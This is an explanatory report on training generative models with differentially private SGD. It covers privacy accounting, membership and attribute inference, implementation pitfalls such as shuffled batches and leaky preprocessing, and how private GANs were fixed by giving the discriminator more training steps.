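# Training generative models with DP-SGD: what the privacy guarantee covers and why inferred religion or politics can fall outside it

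## Synthetic data, differential privacy and the two meanings of semantic privacy

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) is a way of training a machine-learning model so that no single training example changes the result much. Researchers and companies use it to train generative models, which produce new records resembling those in the training data. These new records, called *synthetic data*, stand in for the real ones. They may be pieces of text or *trajectories*, which are ordered sequences of the locations of one person or vehicle, usually with times. DP-SGD comes with a mathematical proof of privacy, but the proof doesn't cover every privacy risk in the synthetic data, and what it leaves out can include a person's religion or politics.

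### Why anyone releases synthetic records

Trajectories, which smartphones collect in bulk, are useful for navigation services, research and pandemic control, but they are hard to share. Buchholz, Abuadbba and colleagues (2024), in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", security researchers' term for a critical survey), list religious, political and sexual beliefs among the details a trajectory can expose. Deleting names does little to protect people, because a few recorded points single out most phone users. Older protection methods add noise to the real trajectories, which can make a car appear to cross a river and leaves zigzags that an attacker's model can partly smooth away. With a generator, data holders can instead publish invented trips with the same overall pattern and keep the real ones private.

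Demand for synthetic text comes largely from software development. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a guide written mostly at Google, that public text for training is running out, and that paid contractors talk to an assistant in a tidier and more self-censored way than real users do. Engineers who are not allowed to look at users' data cannot debug with it, filter it or have people label it, but they can do all of this with a private synthetic copy. Releasing the copy instead of the generator also gives an attacker less to work with, because the owner can delete the generator afterwards. In academic research, the obstacle to sharing data is often legal or contractual, and Templ, Thees and Müller (2026) note in *RAPID* that only 23% of projects funded by the Swiss National Science Foundation provide open data.

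Synthetic data can still reveal private information, because a generator can memorise training records and output near-copies of them. Ponomareva and colleagues say the belief that synthetic data is inherently private is common and dangerous.

### The generators

A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) consists of two neural networks with opposed goals. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into a fake record. The discriminator $D$ receives real and fake records and outputs, for each, the probability that it is real. Training alternates between the two, so that $D$ gets better at telling the records apart and $G$ gets better at producing records that $D$ scores as real. Formally this is a zero-sum game over a single score $V$:

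$$V \;=\; \underset{\text{real records } x}{\text{mean}}\ \log D(x) \;+\; \underset{\text{noise } z}{\text{mean}}\ \log\bigl(1-D(G(z))\bigr)$$

Training adjusts $D$ to raise $V$ and $G$ to lower it. In this basic design the real records $x$ enter only through $D$.

Sequence models build a record one element at a time. A *recurrent neural network* processes a trajectory location by location, keeping a running summary of earlier locations, called a hidden state, that it uses to predict the next one. The usual variant, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), retains information over longer sequences. A *transformer*, the design behind large language models, replaces the running summary with self-attention. It splits text into short units called tokens, converts each into a vector that also encodes its position, and computes how much every token should influence the representation of the others.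 It generates text by predicting the next token, appending it and repeating the process.

A *diffusion model* uses a network trained to remove noise. The developer adds random noise to each real record in small steps until nothing recognisable remains, and trains the network to reverse those steps. To generate a new record, the network starts with pure noise and removes it step by step until a clean record is left. The method is best known from image generators, but it also works on lists of coordinates.

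All of these can take a *conditional input*, which is information the user supplies at generation time. It may range from a harmless start point to a real person's trajectory.

### What differential privacy bounds

Differential privacy (DP) is a property of an algorithm, for instance of a whole training run whose output is the finished model. Call two datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ *neighbouring* if one contains a single record more than the other and they agree in everything else. A randomised algorithm $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy if, for all neighbouring datasets and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

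$$\Pr[M(D_1)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_2)\in S] + \delta .$$

Smaller values of epsilon and delta mean a stronger guarantee. Two published epsilons are not always comparable, because some researchers define neighbours by replacing a record instead of adding or removing one. Ponomareva and colleagues count the replacement definition as roughly twice as strong at the same epsilon. Researchers must also choose the unit of privacy, which is what counts as "a record" (one trip, for example, or everything a person ever contributed).

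Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, give a feel for the numbers. Employees answer yes or no to the question whether their manager supports them adequately, and the manager sees only noisy totals. Suppose the manager thinks it 50% likely that a particular employee answered no. If the totals satisfy DP with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, that belief will lie between 48% and 52% afterwards, even if the manager knows how everyone else answered. For an observer who wonders whether someone's record is in the data at all, and starts from probability $p$, the updated probability stays between

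$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)e^{\varepsilon}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{p}{p+(1-p)e^{-\varepsilon}} .$$

If an observer again starts out 50% certain, an epsilon of 1 allows that certainty to move to anywhere from 27% to 73%. An epsilon of 10 allows it to reach 99.995%, which is almost no limit. Ponomareva and colleagues nevertheless consider values below 10 reasonable and values below 1 strong. The formula describes a worst case in which the observer knows every record but one, and real attackers usually know far less. Still, readers learn very little from the label "differentially private" if epsilon isn't given.

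Delta permits a small additive violation. Buchholz and colleagues suggest $1/n$ for a dataset of $n$ records, and Ponomareva and colleagues suggest a somewhat lower value, with good reason. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, describe an algorithm that publishes the full record of one person picked at random. For datasets of fixed size, this algorithm satisfies the inequality above with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 1/n$.

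Two consequences of the definition matter most in practice. The first is *post-processing*, which means that any computation on a DP output keeps the guarantee, provided it does not use the private data again. If a city publishes a noisy count of 10,012.7 tram riders, anyone may round it to 10,000 or use it in a forecast without weakening the riders' privacy. For the same reason, the owner of a generator trained under DP can draw any number of synthetic records from it without weakening the guarantee. But if someone gives the generator a real trajectory as conditional input, the proof about training does not cover that trajectory. Buchholz and colleagues list access to real data through such side channels among the common errors in published privacy claims.

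*Composition* describes how privacy guarantees combine when the same data is used repeatedly. If the city publishes two statistics about the same riders, each with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the pair satisfies DP with $\varepsilon = 1$. Deltas add up too. Plain addition gives too loose a bound for training, which may use the data thousands of times. A thousand steps at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ each would sum to 10, but a sharper theorem, advanced composition, reduces the total to about 1.6 if a delta of $10^{-5}$ is allowed. DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient and adds noise at every step, needs such theorems to give a useful guarantee.

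### Three things an attacker may want to infer

*Membership inference* is the attempt to determine whether a given record was in the training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that this can be harmful by itself, because learning that someone's record is in a study of a rare disease reveals their diagnosis. DP directly limits this attack, since its definition implies an upper bound on the attacker's success.

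*Attribute inference* means deducing an unstated fact about a person from other data. NIST's glossary entry on *attribute inference attacks* limits the target to a training record about which the attacker already knows something. From here on, this report uses the term more broadly to include people who were never in the data. The survey *Privacy-Preserving Generative Models* (2025) describes an attack on GANs that shows the difference. The attacker has the generated records and parts of some real ones, and first looks for a record that matches the target on the known attributes. If there is a match, the attacker copies the missing value from it; otherwise, the attacker uses the released data to predict the value. DP can weaken the matching step where it depends on traces of one particular record, but the prediction step needs only a pattern that many records share.

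Templ and colleagues tried the second route on a public file modelled on the European Union's household income survey. They generated a fully synthetic version, trained a classifier only on that version, and used it to predict marital status in the original rows with 82% accuracy. Their generator was not differentially private, so the experiment demonstrates the attack but doesn't test how well DP resists it. They also warn that raw accuracy is misleading when one answer is much more common than the others, and they don't report how accurate it would be to always guess the most common marital status.

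*Property inference* tries to learn facts about the training set as a whole, such as what share of patients has diabetes or what share of posts supports a given party. *QuanText* (Wang, Lin and Fanti, 2026) explains why DP does little to prevent this. The noise that hides individual records has zero mean, so its effects largely cancel in the aggregate. In a set of 100,000 posts, one post changes the share by at most a thousandth of a percentage point, and noise large enough to hide that post can leave the share almost unchanged. NIST also reports negative results from attempts to stop property inference with DP. If nearly everyone in a recognisable group holds one political view, someone who learns that share can make a good guess about each member's view.

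### Two senses of "semantic"

Privacy researchers divide definitions of privacy into *syntactic* and *semantic* ones. A syntactic definition is a condition on the form of the published data. The best-known is *k-anonymity*, which requires every combination of identifying details in a table, such as age, sex and postcode, to occur in at least $k$ rows. Anyone can check this by looking at the table. But a table that meets the condition can still reveal private facts. Suppose a 5-anonymous table contains exactly five women aged 40 in a certain postcode, all members of the same church. Anyone who knows that a neighbour of that description is in the table can infer her church.

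A semantic definition instead limits what an observer can conclude, whatever the observer knew beforehand. The word comes from cryptography, where "semantic security" has long described encryption in terms of an adversary's knowledge. Buchholz and colleagues treat DP as the leading semantic notion, and when they ask for "semantic privacy guarantees" in a trajectory generator, DP is what they have in mind. (A "semantic trajectory", in the same literature, is something else again: one whose points carry labels such as *shop* or *gym*.)

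According to *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (2008), Cynthia Dwork and Frank McSherry first proposed semantic privacy informally and observed its equivalence to DP. Kasiviswanathan and Smith turned the idea into a formal definition. Take an observer with any prior beliefs about a database, and let the observer see an output $t$. Write $\bar b_0$ for the observer's updated beliefs if the algorithm ran on the real data, and $\bar b_i$ for the updated beliefs if it ran with person $i$'s record replaced by a default value. The algorithm has *$\varepsilon$-semantic privacy* if, for every prior, every output and every person,

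$$\mathrm{SD}\big(\bar b_0[\cdot\,|\,t],\ \bar b_i[\cdot\,|\,t]\big) \le \varepsilon ,$$

where SD is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sets of beliefs give to any event. For small epsilon this is the same requirement as DP, up to a change in the parameter.

Both sets of beliefs in that formula are held after a release, so the formula does not limit how far the observer moves from what they believed before. Kasiviswanathan and Smith give the example of an insurer that learns from a clinical study that smoking is linked to lung disease, and raises the premiums of all smokers. Alice, who smokes, pays more, but she would have paid more even if she had stayed out of the study. The study can therefore satisfy the definition even though the insurer draws a new and unwelcome conclusion about her health.

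The second use of "semantic privacy" concerns such conclusions. *SoK* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of language models, defines it as protecting sensitive attributes that the data do not state but that someone can infer from them, often using context or outside knowledge. It contrasts this with *data privacy*, which for a language model means protecting the verbatim content of the training data. In its example, a model never prints a password built on the date 2000-04-01, but writes that the password's owner likes combinations of her birth year and a spring date. If the password occurs only in one person's records, the leak depends on those records, so a DP guarantee that covers all of them limits it, even when the model paraphrases. The hard cases for DP are inferences that do not depend on any particular record.

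Deleting the words that name a sensitive attribute also does little to prevent its inference. *InferPriv* (2026) tested assistants that keep notes about their users, and measured how often their replies conveyed information that someone could use to infer a sensitive attribute. When the prompt asked the assistants to pay attention to privacy, the rate was 21.0% with notes that mostly named the attribute, and 20.6% after the researchers removed those mentions but kept the surrounding facts. The result shows how much context can reveal about an unnamed attribute, but it has no bearing on DP-SGD because the notes were in the model's input, not its training data.

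The same model can pass the first test and fail the second. For example, a transport agency might train a trajectory generator under DP on data that doesn't include religion. In the real data, 1,000 riders get off at a certain tram stop around noon on Fridays, and 900 of them walk on to the same building. The synthetic trips reproduce this pattern, as they must to be useful for planning. Alice's employer knows that she gets off at that stop every Friday, and he can see on a map that the building is a mosque, so he concludes that she is probably Muslim.

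If Alice was one of the 900, removing her from the training data lowers the share from 90.0% to 899 in 999, or 89.99%. Even if the agency published only the count, with enough noise for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the noise would typically be about ten riders, or one percentage point. The employer reaches the same conclusion with or without her record, so the guarantee holds, but it doesn't prevent this inference about her religion.

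Whether the agency has wronged Alice is disputed because people disagree about which baseline to use. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius held that a release discloses something whenever it lets people determine a sensitive value more accurately than they could without it. By that standard Alice has suffered a disclosure. Defenders of DP compare the release with the same release minus her record, find no difference, and see no breach specific to her. They can add that Dalenius's standard is unattainable for useful data. Templ and colleagues, who want more attention to inferential risk, concede that eliminating it would mean destroying every meaningful relationship between sensitive and other variables. But that argument concerns what a publisher can promise, and gives Alice no reason to think that her employer will not guess. Since the first sense of *semantic privacy* is already called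 differential privacy, the term is used from here on in the second sense, extended from language models to trajectories, to mean the protection of sensitive attributes that the data do not state but allow someone to infer.

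## What DP-SGD proves about a trained model

Training reads the private data thousands of times, and nobody can work out exactly how the finished model depends on any one record. Noise added only at the end would have to be large enough for the worst possible dependence, and Abadi, McMahan and colleagues warned in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) that so much noise would ruin the model. Their algorithm, DP-SGD, instead limits each record's influence during training.

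### One step of training

A model's parameters are a long list of numbers $\theta$. The *loss* $\ell(\theta,x)$ measures how badly the model fits record $x$, and its *gradient* points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) picks a random batch of records, averages their gradients and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. DP-SGD changes how the average is formed. With $N$ records, an expected batch size $B$, a clipping norm $C$, a noise multiplier $\sigma$ and a step size $\eta$, one step runs as follows:

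1. Put each record in the batch with probability $q = B/N$, independently of all the others.
2. Compute a separate gradient $g_i = \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta, x_i)$ for every record in the batch.
3. Shorten any gradient longer than $C$ to length $C$, keeping its direction: $\bar g_i = g_i / \max(1, \lVert g_i\rVert / C)$.
4. Sum the results, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate, and divide by $B$:
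$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\Bigl(\sum_i \bar g_i + \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\Bigr)$$
5. Update the parameters: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\tilde g$.

Take a model with two parameters, currently $(1, 1)$, and let $C = 1$, $\sigma = 1$, $B = 3$ and $\eta = 0.1$. Three records enter the batch.

| Record | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0) |
| 2 | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
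| 3 | (0, −2) | 2 | (0, −1) |

The clipped gradients add up to $(1.2, -0.2)$. Suppose the noise is $(-0.3, 0.8)$. The noisy sum is then $(0.9, 0.6)$, the average is $(0.3, 0.2)$, and the parameters move to $(0.97, 0.98)$. The noise has moved the second parameter in the wrong direction, which is unsurprising with three records. The noise in the sum does not grow with the batch, so its standard deviation in the average falls from $1/3$ at $B = 3$ to $1/3{,}000$ at $B = 3{,}000$. DP training therefore needs much larger batches than ordinary training.

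Deleting the second record changes the clipped sum from $(1.2, -0.2)$ to $(0.6, -1.0)$, a shift of length 1. No record can shift the sum by more than $C$, so its sensitivity is $C$. Without clipping, the same deletion would have shifted the sum by 5, and another record could have shifted it by any amount. The noise is always $\sigma$ times the largest possible shift, so epsilon depends on $\sigma$ and not on $C$. But $C$ does affect accuracy. If it is too small, the average can point in a quite different direction from the true gradient, and if it is too large, it adds noise for no benefit.

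The noisy gradients are the DP output, and everything computed from them is post-processing. The guarantee therefore covers every intermediate version of the model as well as the final one, and it still holds if the engineer replaces the plain update with another optimiser such as Adam. In a GAN, the engineer applies DP-SGD to the discriminator, the network that takes the real records as input.

### Random batches and the running total

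A record that stays out of a batch has no influence on that step. As long as nobody outside learns which records were in, this uncertainty strengthens the guarantee. If a step satisfies DP with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta = 0$ for the records in the batch, it satisfies DP for the whole dataset with

$$\varepsilon' = \ln\bigl(1 + q\,(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)\bigr),$$

which is close to $q\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a batch that takes in 1% of the data, $\varepsilon'$ is 0.017. Researchers call this effect *privacy amplification by sampling*.

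A program called a *privacy accountant* then adds up the cost of all steps. It works with the *privacy loss* of an output $o$, which compares how probable that output is on two neighbouring datasets:

$$c(o) = \ln\frac{\Pr[M(D_1)=o]}{\Pr[M(D_2)=o]}$$

The privacy loss at each step is random because the noise is random. On some steps the output makes the record's presence look more likely, and on others less likely, so the losses partly cancel when added. Simply adding the epsilons ignores this cancellation, and even advanced composition doesn't use the fact that the noise is Gaussian.

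The *moments accountant* of Abadi and colleagues does use it. For a range of values $\lambda$ it bounds $\alpha(\lambda) = \ln \mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda c}]$, a quantity that grows quickly if large losses are likely. These bounds simply add up over the steps, and at the end the accountant converts the total into a guarantee:

$$\delta = \min_\lambda\, \exp\bigl(\alpha_{\text{total}}(\lambda) - \lambda\varepsilon\bigr)$$

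For 10,000 steps with $q = 0.01$, $\sigma = 4$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, this gives an epsilon of 1.26, compared with 9.34 from the best earlier theorem. For 40,000 steps, it gives 2.55, compared with 24.22. Quadrupling the steps only about doubles epsilon because, in this range, epsilon grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. Sampling lowers the privacy loss even more than the improved accounting does. If a record took part in all 10,000 steps with its gradient at the clipping limit, its privacy loss would average about 312 at the same noise level.

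The moments accountant, which researchers later recast as *Rényi differential privacy*, gives only an upper bound on epsilon. Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021), in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, compute nearly the whole distribution of the total privacy loss. They divide the distribution for one step into narrow intervals, then combine the steps with a fast Fourier transform, a standard way to find the distribution of a sum. Their upper and lower limits on epsilon almost coincide. In their test on DP-SGD, the moments accountant put epsilon well above the true value, which leads engineers to add more noise than they need and makes the model less accurate. Another accountant, based on a normal approximation, put epsilon well below the true value, which is worse because the published guarantee is then stronger than the real one.

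### Epsilon and delta as odds

The limits on an observer's certainty about membership, given earlier as formulas, are easier to read as odds. Seeing the model multiplies an attacker's odds that a record was included by the ratio of two probabilities, that of this model with the record and that of this model without it. Under pure DP, where $\delta = 0$, the ratio is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$:

$$\text{odds after} \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{odds before}$$

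*Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) derives the resulting ceiling on certainty for any prior. Some values:

| Epsilon | Factor on the odds | Ceiling from a 50% prior | Ceiling from a 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 17% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

At an epsilon of 1, someone who thought it unlikely that a given trip was in the data will still think so after seeing the trained model, but at an epsilon of 10 the same person could become almost certain that it was without violating the guarantee.

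According to *That which we call private* (2019), under this guarantee the share of members that an attack correctly identifies is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the share of outsiders that it wrongly flags, plus delta. An attack that wrongly flags 1% of outsiders can therefore catch no more than about 2.7% of members when epsilon is 1. At the same rate of wrong flags, an epsilon of 10 gives a limit far above 100%, so the formula doesn't restrict how many members the attack can catch.

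Delta is roughly the probability that the privacy loss exceeds epsilon, and *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms* (2022) treats it that way. Strictly, an output whose loss barely exceeds epsilon adds only a small fraction of its probability to delta, so the loss can slightly exceed epsilon with probability greater than delta.

*What is the Cost of Differential Privacy for Deep Learning-Based Trajectory Generation?* (Buchholz, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives $\delta = 1/n^{1.1}$ as an example of good practice. The paper tests generators on taxi trips from the Portuguese city of Porto, where about 1.25 million training trajectories give a $\delta$ of about 2 in 10 million. The algorithm described earlier, which publishes one randomly chosen record, meets $\delta = 1/n$ even if it publishes a record in every release. At this dataset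 size, the stricter $\delta$ would still let it publish a record in about one release in four.

DP-SGD does not fail in this way, because its Gaussian noise never suddenly vanishes. If the bound fails at one epsilon, a somewhat larger epsilon still holds with a smaller delta. A single training run thus satisfies a whole curve of $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ pairs, and *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) points out that whoever reports the result can get a smaller epsilon by choosing a larger delta. The pair published for the redistricting data of the 2020 US census, $(19.61, 10^{-10})$, places virtually no limit on an attacker when taken alone. The full curve can be more informative. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of a DP-SGD run whose curve shows that an attack that wrongly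 flags 10% of outsiders can catch at most 61% of members, and recommends summarising the curve with a single number.

### Adding a record or replacing one

All these figures assume *add-or-remove* adjacency, meaning that neighbouring datasets differ by the presence of one record. *Replace-one* adjacency, in which one record is swapped for another, is stricter. In the worked step, deleting the clipped gradient $(0.6, 0.8)$ shifts the sum by 1, but swapping it for $(-0.6, -0.8)$ shifts it by 2. With the same noise, an epsilon of 1 under add-or-remove therefore corresponds to roughly 2 under replace-one.

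The distinction matters when the attacker already knows that Alice is in the data and wants to know which of two possible trips is hers. Changing one trip into the other takes a removal and an addition. Under pure DP with an add-or-remove epsilon of 1, the attacker's odds can therefore change by a factor of up to $e^2$, so a belief of 50% can rise to 88%, compared with 73% for a single addition or removal.

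A third version, *zero-out* adjacency, replaces the record with a blank whose gradient is zero. Its guarantee is close in strength to that of add-or-remove adjacency, and researchers use it to analyse training schemes that need a fixed number of records.

### What the number assumes

The privacy accountant takes a noise level, a sampling rate and a number of steps as input. It cannot check whether the training followed the rules its formulas assume.

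The rule engineers break most often is the algorithm's first step, *Poisson sampling*, which selects each record independently. It produces batches of varying size, which are poorly suited to deep learning hardware and software, and it requires random access to datasets that may not fit in memory. Engineers usually shuffle the records and cut the list into equal batches instead. Abadi and colleagues said they did this in practice but assumed Poisson sampling to make the analysis easier. *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) says it is common to shuffle the records but report the privacy guarantee calculated for Poisson sampling.

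Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, showed how wrong that figure can be by comparing the two schemes for one pass through the data in 10,000 steps, with $\delta = 10^{-6}$. At $\sigma = 0.5$, epsilon was below 1.96 with Poisson sampling and above 10.99 with shuffling. Leaving delta aside, that raises the ceiling from a 50% prior from 88% to 99.998%. Batches in a fixed order give an epsilon of about 11.00, so shuffling added hardly any protection. With more noise, at $\sigma = 1.3$, epsilon was still more than eight times as high with shuffling, but both values were small (below 0.031 with Poisson sampling and above 0.26 with shuffling).

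The trouble comes from the fixed batch size, because the batch that contains the target has room for one fewer of the other records. An attacker who knows those records may notice the missing contribution and find the target's batch, which removes the benefit of random selection. With Poisson sampling, the attacker can't use the other records to work out where the target is.

Chua and colleagues built their example to be as bad as possible, so other shuffled models may leak less. Still, Che and Xu (2026), in *Privacy Amplification Without Independence*, cite audits that found privacy losses of up to four times the reported guarantee, and note that nobody yet has a tight formula for shuffling. They see more promise in *random allocation*, in which each record joins a fixed number of randomly chosen batches. *Better Batches, Better Privacy* (2026) offers empirical evidence that this improves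 on Poisson sampling. Che and Xu prove that the advantage does not extend to the whole curve of epsilon and delta, so engineers cannot just reuse the old software. A Rényi accountant restricted to whole-number orders from 2 upwards still gives a valid bound on how visible a record's presence is, but the sharper numerical accountants do not if they start from the Poisson loss distribution. Anyone who has already trained on shuffled batches can also publish a guarantee that claims no benefit from sampling, as the practical guide *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) suggests.

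Engineers usually tune a model by trying several step sizes, batch sizes and clipping norms and keeping the best result. This weakens the guarantee, because each trial uses the private data again. Twenty trials with an epsilon of 1 each add up to 20 by simple composition. Counting them as one long run brings the total closer to 4.5, if the square-root rule holds, and newer methods that draw the number of trials at random and release only the best result lower it further. These totals hold only if every trial uses DP. *How to DP-fy ML* cites a demonstration that the choice of settings can reveal unusual records when the trials were not private. The demonstration used small models of an older type, and the guide describes DP training of the final model as far more important than private tuning.

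Some standard advice can lead to this mistake. Abadi and colleagues recommend setting the clipping norm to the median length of the unclipped gradients, and *How to DP-fy ML* describes searching for this norm with the noise switched off. If either procedure uses private data, the guarantee for the final run does not cover it. *How to DP-fy ML* favors doing all tuning on similar public data.

Preprocessing can do more damage, because it often looks harmless. Suppose an agency divides a region into grid cells and keeps only those that appear in at least one real trip. If only one person ever drove to a remote farmhouse, its cell is on the list because of that person. Publishing the list with the model reveals the trip with certainty, no matter how much noise was added to the gradients. A grid taken from a public map avoids the problem. If preprocessing has to use the real data, it needs its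 own noise and its own share of the privacy budget. Abadi and colleagues did this when they compressed images from 784 numbers to 60 before training, and Ponomareva and colleagues extend the rule to any analysis of sensitive data, even counts and variances.

A related coding error can affect location models, many of which store a separate row of parameters for each place. A trip produces gradients only for the rows of the places it visits, so an optimiser may skip the other rows for efficiency. If it also adds no noise to them, anyone who sees which rows changed can tell which places occurred in the batch, and the proof no longer applies.

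### The argument over large epsilons

If all the assumptions hold and epsilon is 10, the guarantee allows one record to make some outcome up to 22,026 times as likely. Critics call such guarantees "DP in the name only". Defenders reply that the bound describes an attacker who hardly ever exists. This attacker knows or controls all the other records, sees the noisy gradient of every step, and has only one yes-or-no question left to answer. A real attacker usually sees only the finished model or its synthetic data, and wants to reconstruct much more than a single bit of information. *How to DP-fy ML* reports experiments that support this view, including one in which training at an epsilon of 320 cut the success of text extraction fifteenfold.

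Some theory also supports the defence. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) considers an attacker who knows a pool of candidates but not which half of them went into training. It constructs an algorithm that does not satisfy pure DP for any finite epsilon, yet this attacker can correctly guess a record's membership at most two-thirds of the time. A huge epsilon is therefore compatible with good protection against attackers who know little. The privacy proof for DP-SGD may also be pessimistic because it treats every intermediate gradient as public. Under certain conditions on the training, keeping these gradients secret provably improves the guarantee, most of all for records used early.

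The good results at large epsilons do not extend to an attacker who knows a great deal. When researchers gave an attacker the powers that the DP definition assumes, its success came close to the theoretical maximum. It is also unclear whether the noise produces those good results. Clipping alone stops many membership attacks, and in some tests ordinary measures against overfitting, which need less computation, protected about as well as DP with a large epsilon.

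These measures don't limit what attacks that nobody has invented yet could reveal. An audit, in which researchers attack their own model, establishes a minimum amount of leakage, and a better attack next year may find more. The DP proof establishes a maximum that no attack can exceed if its assumptions hold. It does not show how close the actual model comes to that maximum, and it covers only the difference that one record makes. At large epsilons it is sensible to have both kinds of evidence, and *How to DP-fy ML* recommends supplementing DP training with audits in that case.

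In the same guide, the familiar epsilon limit of 10 applies only if the guarantee covers everything one person contributed. For instance, Google's Spanish keyboard model had an epsilon of 8.9, with a guarantee that covered all the training data on a user's device. Buchholz and colleagues also call 10 a realistic value for trajectories, but their guarantee covers a single trip rather than all the trips a taxi driver makes.

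## Proofs for GANs: which network must receive the noise

When training a GAN with DP-SGD, practitioners usually add the noise to the discriminator, because it is the only one of the two networks that processes real records. The generator learns only from the discriminator's scores. If every discriminator update satisfies DP, the generator's training is a computation on DP outputs, and post-processing extends the guarantee to the generator and every record it produces.

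This argument fails if the generator gets any information about the real records by another route, or if some part of the discriminator's update receives no noise. Both errors have appeared in published GANs.

### Noise on the discriminator

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2018) introduced the standard design, DPGAN, in *Differentially Private Generative Adversarial Network*. It is a *Wasserstein GAN*, whose discriminator gives each record a score of any size instead of a probability, and learns to widen the gap between the average scores of real and fake records. Wasserstein training works only if similar records get similar scores. DPGAN ensures this by limiting every discriminator weight to a small range after each update (−0.01 to 0.01 in one experiment). Xie and colleagues prove that small weights also limit the length of each record's gradient to some constant $c_g$, so they skip gradient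 clipping and add noise with standard deviation $\sigma_n c_g$ to the sum of the gradients.

The design is sound, but the published epsilon is not. According to the paper's main lemma, $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-DP requires

$$\sigma_n = \frac{2q\sqrt{n_d\,\ln(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon},$$

where $q$ is the sampling rate and $n_d$ is the number of discriminator updates between two generator updates. The lemma covers one such round. The theorem that follows asserts the guarantee for the finished generator, which in the experiment on MNIST (60,000 small images of handwritten digits) took 500,000 rounds of five updates each. Torkzadehmahani, Kairouz and Paten (2020), in *DP-CGAN*, remarked that it was unclear how DPGAN accounts for its overall budget.

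With the MNIST settings, which use batches of 64 and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the lemma gives $\sigma_n = 0.016$ for an epsilon of 1. Counting all 2.5 million discriminator updates in the same formula gives 11.4, about 700 times as much noise. Even for a single round, 0.016 is too little. A record whose gradient reached the limit $c_g$ would shift the noisy sum by about 60 standard deviations, which is unmistakable, and its chance of being in one of the round's five batches is 0.5%, far above delta.

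DP-CGAN corrects the accounting by clipping the gradients of real and fake records separately, summing them and adding noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$. Removing a real record takes away one clipped gradient, so the sum changes by at most $C$, as in ordinary DP-SGD. A Rényi accountant tracks the total privacy loss over all steps, and training stops when the privacy budget runs out.

DP-CGAN also generates a label for each image, so that others can train classifiers on its output. But Chen, Orekondy and Fritz (2020) point out in *GS-WGAN* that DP-CGAN has to treat the training labels as public. That is harmless for digits, but it would be a serious gap if the label were a person's religion.

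### Why the simple method seemed to fail

The first private GANs produced poor images. Researchers usually measure image quality by the *Fréchet inception distance* (FID), which compares the features that an image-recognition network extracts from real and generated images. A lower FID is better. On MNIST at an epsilon of 10, Chen and colleagues measured an FID of 179 for a GAN with DP-SGD on the discriminator. Many researchers concluded that GANs needed a different kind of privacy mechanism. One alternative, PATE-GAN, trains many discriminators on separate parts of the data and adds noise to their votes.

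In *Private GANs, Revisited*, Bie, Kamath and Zhang (2023) traced the simple method's poor results to the training schedule. In their non-private GAN, the discriminator classified about 60% of images correctly just before each generator update. When they added DP noise but kept one discriminator update per generator update, the discriminator's accuracy immediately fell to 50% and never recovered. The generator was then learning from a discriminator that did no better than guessing, and it drifted towards producing the same few images, a failure known as *mode collapse*.

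The remedy was to train the discriminator for more steps before each generator update. With 50 steps instead of one, the FID fell from 205.3 to 18.5, and a classifier trained only on the generated digits got 93.0% of real digits right, up from 40.3%. The change did not weaken the privacy guarantee, because the number of noisy steps on real data stayed at 450,000 and only the number of generator updates fell.

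Two further tests support this explanation. If the noise weakens the discriminator, extra discriminator steps should not help a GAN trained without noise. Taking ten steps per generator update made the non-private GAN worse, raising its FID from 3.4 to 8.3. Bie and colleagues also tried to help the discriminator by reducing the noise at the same epsilon, but with less noise, each step uses more of the privacy budget. At $\sigma = 0.4$ the budget allowed only 360 steps, and the best FID they reached by reducing the noise was 127.1.

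Larger batches also improved the results, as did a schedule that adds discriminator steps whenever the discriminator's accuracy drops too low. The schedule measures accuracy only on fake images, which is post-processing and so uses none of the privacy budget. Measuring it on real images would have used some of that budget.

| Method on MNIST | Epsilon | FID | Accuracy of a classifier trained on the output |
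|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier GAN with DP-SGD on the discriminator | 10 | 179.2 | 63% |
| GS-WGAN | 10 | 61.3 | 80% |
| Bie and colleagues, 50 discriminator steps | 9.3 | 18.5 | 93.0% |
| Bie and colleagues, large batches and adaptive schedule | 9.3 | 12.8 | 95.1% |
| Diffusion model with DP-SGD | 10 | 5.0 | 97.3% |
| GAN without privacy | none | 3.4 | 97.0% |

The simple method beat every more elaborate private GAN in the comparison, and it also did so at an epsilon of 1. One reason is that the elaborate methods had only needed to beat a badly tuned baseline. Another is that they typically divide the data among a thousand or more discriminators, which leaves each with about 60 MNIST images.

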